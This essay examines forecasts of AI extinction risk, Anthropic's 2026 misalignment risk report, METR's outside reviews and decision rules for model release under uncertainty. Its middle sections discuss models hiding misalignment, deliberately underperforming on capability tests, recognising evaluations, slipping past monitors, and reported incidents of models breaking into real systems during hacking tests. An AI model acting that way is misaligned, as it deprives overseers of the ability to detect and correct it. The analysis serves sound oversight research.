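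Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure a hunch with a percent sign and said that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also noted that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong. That is weak evidence because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction, and the Brookhaven collider argument had the same flaw.

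Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained that people in this debate define neither the hazard nor the harm precisely. The phrase in his title came from another researcher, Samuel Marks, and Benthall asked which outcomes could be similarly bad. This is a fair objection to many published figures, since two people can't compare their probabilities of "doom" if only one of them counts a permanent dictatorship as doom. It applies less to Hubinger, who said what would happen and by when.

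Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he explained that he wasn't claiming precision and that the number reflected basic disagreements, which he doesn't expect people to settle in time. This makes his 50% more like a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls than on a fair coin.

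In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers was too uncertain to argue for a particular probability of extinction, but he gave a reason for working on the problem anyway. If mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the probability falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so the calculation doesn't require an exact P(doom). It still depends on how much the work would lower the probability, which nobody has measured either.

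### The case against using these forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that anyone may assign a probability to a unique event, but they object to governments basing policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes those people an explanation that reasonable people could accept. They consider three ways a forecaster could provide one.

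Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, and their choice of reference class might change the estimate by only 20%. To forecast human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

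A forecaster could also use a theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can estimate the risk from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and the actions of governments. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

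A forecaster's good record gives little reason to trust their forecast of human extinction from AI, because someone who predicts elections well may know nothing special about AI, and no one can have a record of predicting human extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They also suspect the forecasts are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Uncertainty can also raise an estimate, as it did with argument error. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

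### A hundred million forecasts

Even with unlimited ordinary forecasts to check, an evaluator might not detect that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million, and otherwise reports the true probability.

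A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The two forecasters differ on only about 1 event in 100. Even on those events, the exaggerator usually scores only slightly worse, because a 1% forecast for something that doesn't happen still scores well. The average difference in their scores is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001.

Luck changes a single score by far more than that difference. Its effect on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1 divided by the square of the difference. The better forecaster therefore needs 1/0.01⁴, or about a hundred million, forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the number is about a trillion.

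These are only orders of magnitude. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about two billion forecasts. The number is so large partly because the forecasters predict different events, so luck affects each forecaster separately. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,100 would be enough. The exaggerator's forecasts would imply 11 occurrences among them, when only five or six would be expected.

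A forecaster who greatly exaggerates probabilities is even easier to catch. By the rule of three, if someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5%.

People can detect whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks if they collect enough forecasts of rare events. For extinction, they would have to assume that a forecaster who is accurate about floods, bank failures and epidemics is also accurate about AI. This is again the problem of the missing reference class, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

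### What the forecasts might still be good for

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is a claim about its probability, and readers may take it to mean anything from 5% to one in a billion.

Numerical forecasts also help people work out how to react to news. Suppose one person puts the probability of AI extinction at one in a million and that of a major AI-assisted blackout in the next five years at 1%. A second person puts them at 10% and 80%. If the blackout happens, the first person's probability of extinction can rise as much as a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, while the second person's can't go above 12.5%. If it doesn't happen, the second person may have to become less worried. Whether the blackout happens would test part of each person's view long before anyone can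 know about extinction.

People can also sometimes make useful forecasts about events that seem unique and have no obvious reference class. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Commentators disagreed during this period about whether an invasion was likely. Russia invaded on 24 February. This one success is weak evidence, and the forecasters had a steady supply of news about troop movements.

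Publishing numbers also makes forecasters accountable. If someone's predictions about AI progress are consistently wrong, others have reason to trust their longer-term predictions less. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasts of AI abilities and economic effects when the outcomes are clear. But two people can predict next year's models equally well and still disagree completely about whether those models will be dangerous.

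Another reply is that if risk estimates are unreliable, the case against restricting AI is weakened too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader thought the policies should also work if it were high. The essay does justify treating the two sides differently, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

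That principle concerns government and doesn't transfer easily to a developer deciding whether to release its own model. Waiting doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and releasing the model may expose other people to a risk they haven't accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. For a release decision, their argument is a reason to distrust a low estimate such as 0.01% as much as a high one such as 10%.

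Another reader argued that AI lacks the clear baseline that asteroids have, where the risk without any human response is the starting point for deciding whether to build defences. Companies make AI systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so a forecast of extinction includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. To decide on a particular safeguard, a developer needs to know how the probability would differ with and without it, which a single P(doom) doesn't show.

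### Arguing despite different views of uncertainty

Some disagreements about P(doom) are about how much to allow for the unknown. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) distinguishes people who report what their own model of the world implies from those who first adjust for gaps in the model that they can't identify. Ngo calls the uncertainty from these gaps Knightian, although some of it concerns unknown unknowns.

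He gives an example of how this goes wrong. One person says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%, because they see almost no way for humanity to survive. The other replies that nobody can predict the future that well. They then argue about whether anyone could justify 90%, and never discuss why the first person sees so few ways to survive.

Ngo suggests that the first person describe the model instead: "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." The listener might turn this into a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, but can ask about the paths in any case. He advises people who do give a number to say whether it allows for what they may have missed.

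Allowing for model error doesn't always make a forecast less alarming. As with argument error, the result depends on the risk the forecaster would assign if the model were wrong. Suppose a model implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly flawed. Their overall probability is 66% if they would put the risk at 10% given a flawed model, and 78% if they would put it at 50%. One commenter on Ngo's post said that being unable to predict when and how advanced AI will arrive made him more pessimistic, because it would also make the AI harder to control.

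Other commenters doubted that better wording would settle much, since some people really do disagree about how far anyone can reason about a new technology. Ngo accepted that the disagreement was deep but thought people could often set it aside and discuss the details. One commenter proposed that forecasters name the conditions under which their models would fail. A developer could likewise say that it puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 1%, assuming that criminals can't steal the AI system and that the system behaves the same in use as in tests. A security expert who distrusts the 1% can then examine the developer's defences against theft, and an evaluator can look for signs that the system recognises when it is being tested.

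## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the level of risk with words such as "low" and "very low" instead of numerical probabilities. The 186-page report covers three possible sources of catastrophe: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section lays out its reasoning most formally. It covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

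### From misaligned computations to one rating

Anthropic calls a particular computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The risk is the catastrophic harm expected from all such computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. Nobody can observe this total directly, because a misaligned computation can produce an output that looks harmless.

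Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

- harm through eight listed pathways, from misalignment that nobody intended
- harm through any other pathway, also from misalignment that nobody intended
- harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system engineered on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data

Most of the section is about the first part, which Anthropic splits into misalignment it has reason to think exists, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment affects such a broad range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing, while context-dependent misalignment is narrow enough to be missed. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

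| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but useful only if someone can measure the terms. Anthropic has examples of known misalignment that it can count and study, but none of the two unknown kinds, so the ratings in those rows are judgements based on indirect evidence.

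None of the argument's eight numbered claims contains a figure, and none of the definitions Mowshowitz goes through, which cover terms such as "severe" and "pervasive", gives a probability for "low" or "very low". Without probabilities, readers can rank the ratings but can't tell how far apart they are, and multiplying the ratings adds to the uncertainty. Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean 10%, another takes it to mean 1%, and both treat "high" as practically certain. For known misalignment, the first reader gets an expected harm of 1% of a full catastrophe (10% of 10%) and the second gets 0.01%, a difference of a factor of 100, even though they agree with every rating in the row.

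Another difficulty is that the last column should give the share of *harm* that gets past the safeguards, but tests of monitoring usually measure the share of *cases*. Suppose nine incidents in ten are minor and monitoring stops all of them, but it misses the tenth, which does 100 times as much damage as each minor one. The safeguards then stop 90% of cases but only about 8% of the harm.

A safeguard may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a disclosure in the weapons section of the same report. Filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for those chats for eleven months. This has no direct bearing on misalignment, but it is a reason to allow for ordinary mistakes when rating how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

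### Why "very low" became "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. It kept that rating in its later report on the model Mythos Preview, but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In August, it raised the rating to "low".

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues that the claims make the risk from the listed pathways very low, but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". On that account, the new rating mostly reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence in its argument rather than a finding that the models were more dangerous.

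Calling the change "caution" may understate it, though. If the rating reflects expected harm, greater uncertainty can raise it even without extra caution, just as a possible flaw in an argument raises a very small risk estimate based on it.

Mowshowitz noticed that another of Anthropic's claims rules out a rating of "very low" for the total risk. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it must be at least low, however strong the case about the listed pathways is.

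### How much the absence of evidence proves

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it hasn't seen one secretly pursue a harmful aim. Much of its argument treats this as evidence that there is little such behaviour to find. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to notice the behaviour if it existed. Someone who searches a small, well-lit room and sees no elephant can be confident that there isn't one, but seeing no flea is much weaker evidence that the room has no fleas.

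Bayes' rule gives the difference exactly. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a model has a severe hidden misalignment, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that searching a sound model never gives a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of hidden misalignment becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With a starting probability of 10%, the results are:

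| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability of hidden misalignment after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The same clean record can therefore justify a hundredfold reduction or none at all, depending on *d*. Anthropic can't measure *d* from its production models because it knows of no cases of severe hidden misalignment in them. It can train a model to misbehave and check whether its auditors notice, but the result applies to natural misalignment only if that resembles the trained kind. Anthropic thinks deliberately misaligned models have been easy enough to spot that this counts in its favour, but it gives this argument less weight than its experience with earlier models.

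This is why Claim 1 matters so much. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that they do badly on tests of reasoning without writing their thoughts down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. If the claim is true, *d* is high for many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

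Even a modest doubt about Claim 1 limits how much a clean record can lower the probability of hidden misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model would be good enough at hiding to escape every search, and that the search would catch any other misaligned model 99% of the time. Then *d* is about 89%, and a clean record lowers the probability of hidden misalignment from 10% to 1.2%. Over nine tenths of that 1.2% is the probability that the model is one that no search of this type would catch. Even if the search caught every other misaligned model, the probability of hidden misalignment would still be 1.1%.

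The tests behind Claim 1 face the same problem. A model that can hide its intentions might also hide that ability by doing badly on the tests on purpose. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model has strong covert capabilities. Suppose also that a model without them gets a poor result 95% of the time, while a model that has them and does its best gets one 5% of the time. A poor result would then lower the probability to 0.6%. If half of the capable models would deliberately underperform, and so also get poor results 95% of the time, a poor result would lower the probability only to 5.5%.

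Anthropic can reasonably answer by pointing to its record with earlier models. If those models were clumsy at concealment and Mythos 5 was trained in a similar way, it would be surprising if Mythos 5 were suddenly expert at it. But Anthropic lists four limitations for this section. Two are that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A third is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, which would reduce *d* for every test at once.

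Training can reduce *d* too. According to Mowshowitz, the report discloses that Anthropic put a good deal of grading pressure on its models' written reasoning during training. If graders penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to leave such reasoning out, and monitors that read it then have less to find. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, one of Anthropic's models, which raised a related worry that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment tests in particular.

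Anthropic also argues that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that Anthropic would need to catch only one. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be 96%. This is a good reason not to demand perfect monitors. The argument is weaker if the monitors might miss every attempt for the same reason. With a 20% chance that they can't recognise this sort of attempt at all, the figure falls to 77%. The argument is also weaker if a single irreversible act is enough to cause the harm, because the chance of catching that one act is 10%.

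Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic would really notice, given that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests and nobody there knew until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old transcripts. The models hadn't concealed anything very well. Detection was unlikely because nobody had looked in the logs, where the evidence was. Even the first search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material to share with outside reviewers. The much larger search that followed is decent evidence about misbehaviour this visible, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour that a model is trying to hide.

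### Are eight pathways enough?

All of this concerns the eight listed pathways. For any others, Anthropic relies on Claim 7, which holds that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic argues that people at the company thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and identified these eight pathways, and that for each one there is a strong case that it won't happen or that someone would catch or contain it in time.

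The first half of that support is a report of a search, so its strength again depends on *d*, the probability that these people would have thought of a ninth serious pathway if there were one. Nobody has measured that probability. The second half concerns only the eight pathways, so it provides no evidence about a ninth. The headings of the four stated limitations cover covert capabilities, sudden change, evaluation awareness, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than expected, but not missing pathways.

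Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful and even necessary, but not sufficient for Anthropic's purpose. His best point is that Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and then worked out how it would deal with each, so its success with those eight is a poor guide to how it would cope with one it hadn't prepared for. Testing a machine-learning model on its own training examples has the same problem.

Mowshowitz also objects that the list deliberately excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, since this part of the report covers only harm that a model causes through misaligned action. He points to the failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the damage from those failures, he says, was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. A model that corrupts safety research by accident could do as much harm as one that does it on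 purpose.

A better defence of Claim 7 than the effort that went into the list is that most routes to a catastrophe, listed or not, would require a model to carry out a long plan without anyone stopping it. If current models can't do that, an overlooked pathway is less worrying. But this defence makes Claim 7 depend on Claim 1 and on the limits of the models' abilities, so Claim 7 is no longer a separate reason for reassurance, and the defence gets weaker as models become more capable.

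An assessor could partly test the list by comparing it with later incidents. The eight pathways mostly concern AI developers' own research and systems, along with decisions in major governments. Mythos 5's attack on a public software project during the British government's tests in July did not obviously fit any of them. The attack came nowhere near a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute Claim 7, but it does suggest that models can misbehave in ways the list wasn't written to cover. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the test transcripts when it published the report.

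### METR's October review

On 20 October, METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training.

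Of the three factors, METR bases its confidence largely on the limited harm a misaligned model could do, whereas Anthropic also relies on the low probability of severe misalignment and on the chance of stopping it. The argument from limited capabilities can hold even if the alignment tests turn out to be misleading, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it is misaligned. But the argument gives no assurance about the next model, which developers are working to make more capable.

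Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. This is the point about *d* applied to the whole assessment. Suppose the methods would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% when it is higher. A "low" rating, even if correct, would then improve the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only 1.5. Someone who began with a 20% probability that the risk was higher would still put it at 14%.

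Another reason was that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who relied on the published report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the safeguards, even if nothing in the report was false.

The review was fairly light, as the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR made some minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change its conclusions. The published verdict is quite critical, so the veto right doesn't seem to have softened it much. But a veto right can also keep reviews from being published at all, and we can't tell from one published review how often that happens.

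### Automated research and the evidence outsiders can't see

The section on automated research covers the risk that AI systems will speed up research, including AI research, faster than people can manage. Anthropic rated this risk low as well. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company said AI assistance had made its internal AI research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A test is saturated when models already score so well that a better model can't score noticeably higher, so the test no longer distinguishes a small advance from a large one.

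Even the tests that still worked gave conflicting measures of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. Mowshowitz notes that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. On a general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he takes to be about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without giving it broad skills in other areas. If so, the index understates the ability that matters for this risk.

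METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement still matters in practice because Anthropic had concluded that its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards, and a threshold works only if people can tell when a model has reached it.

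METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in the previous report, from February. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence outside the report, namely its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

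That last item is another inference from absence, and a fairly good one. Because Opus 4.6 was publicly available, many people outside Anthropic could have discovered such an ability and had a reason to talk about it. The same inference would be much weaker for Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use.

Outside reviewers gained more access to internal evidence in the autumn. On 15 October, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. For the November review, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had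 made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, especially for anyone who thinks such research is already moving too fast. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Other experts can read METR's conclusion, but they can't check whether they would interpret most of that evidence the same way.

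## Choosing when probabilities are missing

A developer needs more than a rating such as "low" to decide whether to release a model. The decision also depends on how much there is to gain if the model is sound and how much to lose if it isn't. Suppose a developer can choose full deployment to all its customers, staged deployment to a limited group first, or holding the model back. The model either is sound or has a severe hidden defect. The values in this table are invented and cover everything the developer cares about, such as revenue and harm to other people.

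| | Model is sound | Model has a severe hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 | −1,000 |
| Staged deployment | 6 | −50 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

Staged deployment does much less harm than full release if the model is defective, because the developer has a chance to notice the problem and stop, but it also brings less benefit if the model is sound, because fewer people use it.

### Break-even probabilities

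Let *p* be the probability of the defect. Full deployment has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. Staged deployment has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 6 − 56*p*. Holding back is always worth 0.

Full and staged deployment are equally good when 10 − 1,010*p* = 6 − 56*p*, which gives *p* = 4/954, or about 0.42%. Staged deployment and holding back are equally good when 6 = 56*p*, which gives about 10.7%.

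| Probability of the defect | Full deployment | Staged deployment | Holding back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 0 | Full |
| 1% | −0.1 | 5.4 | 0 | Staged |
| 5% | −40.5 | 3.2 | 0 | Staged |
| 10% | −91.0 | 0.4 | 0 | Staged |
| 20% | −192.0 | −5.2 | 0 | Holding back |

So the developer may not need to know *p*. If everyone agrees that it is between 0.5% and 10%, staged deployment is the best choice wherever in that range it lies, and they can stop arguing about the exact value. Sunstein (2024) gives a similar example from government in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they can't say which values in that range are more likely.

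Finding out whether the model has the defect can be worth more than refining the estimated probability that it does. At a 5% probability, the developer expects 3.2 from staged deployment. With a perfect test for the defect, the developer would fully deploy a sound model and hold back a defective one, for an expected value of 9.5. A committee that only moved its estimate from 5% to 3% would add no value, but the test would be worth up to 6.3, the difference between the two expected values.

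The break-even points show how good an imperfect test has to be. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability of the defect and a search finds nothing. To bring the probability below 0.42% and justify full deployment, the search must have had at least a 96% chance of finding the defect if it was there. Without good evidence for that figure, the developer should choose staged deployment.

The break-even points depend on the values in the table. If the loss from a defect under full deployment were 10,000 instead of 1,000, full deployment would be best only when the probability of a defect is below about 0.04%. Staged deployment is a good compromise only when it limits the damage. If the harm could spread well beyond the first users before anyone noticed, so that the loss was 500 instead of 50, staged deployment would be best only when the probability is between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

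### Rules that use only the outcomes

If the developer can't even put bounds on *p*, it might use a rule that depends only on the outcomes. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the developer holds the model back. It would do the same if a sound model were worth a million under staged deployment, or if a defect caused a loss of only 0.01, because maximin depends only on each option's worst outcome.

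An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome the developer could have had. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the model is sound, full deployment is best, so the regret is 0 for full deployment, 4 for staged deployment and 10 for holding back. If the model is defective, holding back is best, and the regrets are 1,000, 50 and 0. The choice is again to hold back, with a largest regret of 10.

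Unlike maximin, this rule gives some weight to missed opportunities. If better monitoring reduced the loss from a defect under staged deployment from 50 to 8, the largest regret for staged deployment would be 8, and the developer would choose it. Oddly, though, removing an option the developer would not have chosen can reverse the choice between the other two. Suppose the board then rules out full deployment. Holding back a sound model now forgoes only 6, so the largest regret for holding back falls from 10 to 6. That is less than the 8 for staged deployment, so the developer would now hold the model back.

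In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which is to take a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes after choosing how much weight to give the worst. With equal weights, full deployment scores −495, staged deployment −22 and holding back 0. With 5% of the weight on the worst outcome, the scores are −40.5, 3.2 and 0, so staged deployment ranks first.

These scores are the same as those for a 5% probability of a defect. In this example, a weight always gives the same scores as an equal probability, because the defect is the worst case for both kinds of deployment. The weight expresses pessimism rather than belief, but the developer still needs a number for it, and the choice still changes at weights of 0.42% and 10.7%.

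Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends methods of this kind to American government agencies, partly because officials have to decide only three things: which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing the two. Farber rightly values having elected or appointed officials make these judgements openly, instead of leaving them hidden in an expert's calculation. But in the developer's case, an official who gave the worst case a weight of 20% and one who gave it 80% would both hold the model back. The choice depends on whether the weight is 10% or 11%, and few people have any feeling for that difference.

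Hurwicz's method also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose two staged releases both have a best outcome of 6 and a worst of −50, but a minor defect would cause a loss of 1 under one plan and 40 under the other. The method rates the two plans as equal. Farber describes a variant that adds a third term for the better-understood outcomes in the middle, but an assessor then needs to know roughly how probable those outcomes are.

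### The lowest expected value over a range

An assessor who can give a range for *p*, or an imprecise probability, can use more of the evidence than maximin does. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied a rule for choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities is highest.

With a range of 0.1% to 5%, both kinds of deployment do worst at 5%, where full deployment is worth −40.5, staged deployment 3.2 and holding back 0, so the developer chooses staged deployment. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, the lowest values are −192, −5.2 and 0, so the developer holds the model back. With a range of 0 to 100%, the rule is the same as maximin.

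Only the upper end of the range matters here. The developer could raise the lower end from 0.1% to 4% without changing either decision. Its staff, outside reviewers and critics should therefore concentrate on whether *p* could be above 10.7%, and whoever settles that question in effect makes the decision. If the developer sets the range itself and wants to release the model, it has a reason to dismiss 20% as implausible. If every expert's estimate counts, one expert who estimates 20% can stop the release, even if fifty others estimate 2%.

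Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't specify what the range should be. Like Savage, they started with a person's preferences. They assumed uncertainty aversion. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow should be at least as happy to let a coin toss choose between them, because this gives an exact one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. They also assumed that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which one the person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who meets these and several more familiar conditions acts as if following their rule with one particular set of probabilities.

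That set therefore reflects the assessor as well as the evidence. When an assessor reports a range of 0.1% to 20%, a reader can't tell whether the evidence allows 20% or the assessor is being cautious. Someone who then applies a cautious rule to a cautious range has counted the caution twice. A developer can reduce this problem by asking people who don't gain from the release to set the range and to write down why the upper end isn't higher or lower.

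*Objective and Subjective Rationality* helps separate conclusions that follow from the range of probabilities from those that depend on caution. In the paper, a choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, staged deployment is better than holding back at every probability, so anyone who accepts the range and the values in the table should agree. Preferring staged deployment to full deployment depends on caution, because full deployment is better between 0.1% and 0.42%. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, no option is better than another at every probability, though staged deployment and holding back would both be far better than full deployment if the true probability were near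 the top. Reasonable people could reject a developer's decision to hold the model back on this evidence.

Farber describes two less cautious versions of the rule. The first takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With the range of 0.1% to 20% and equal weights, staged deployment scores 0.37, just enough to beat holding back. In the second, which Farber attributes to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, an assessor gives each possible probability a weight and also decides how much to dislike not knowing which is right. Staged deployment is worth 5.9 if the probability is 0.1% and −5.2 if it is 20%. With equal weights the average is slightly positive, so an assessor who doesn't mind the uncertainty would accept staged deployment, while one who does would probably prefer a certain 0. This method is more flexible, but an assessor who could supply those weights would already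 know a good deal about the probability.

Farber argues for extra caution when two models of the same situation have completely different implications, because people probably don't understand the situation and the truth may be unlike either model. The urn, for example, may also contain green balls. This argument supports widening the range beyond the models' figures, but it doesn't determine by how much.

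### Rawls, Gardiner and three conditions

Maximin is so cautious that it needs a special defence. The best-known one comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what their own place in it would be. He thought that maximin was an unusual rule, but that three features of a situation could make it reasonable:

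- The person choosing can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The person cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Rawls said that the case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. He also distinguished maximin, as a rule for making choices, from his difference principle, which judges a society by how well off its worst-off members are. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things" and defended the principle without relying on the rule. So someone can accept his theory of justice and still reject maximin as a rule for deciding whether an AI system is safe to deploy.

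In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the three conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In Sunstein's account, Gardiner imagined a choice between an option that leads either to $100 or to being shot and an option that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities and doesn't care much about an extra $50 should choose the second option. The first might be better if the person knew that the chance of getting the $100 was 99.99999%.

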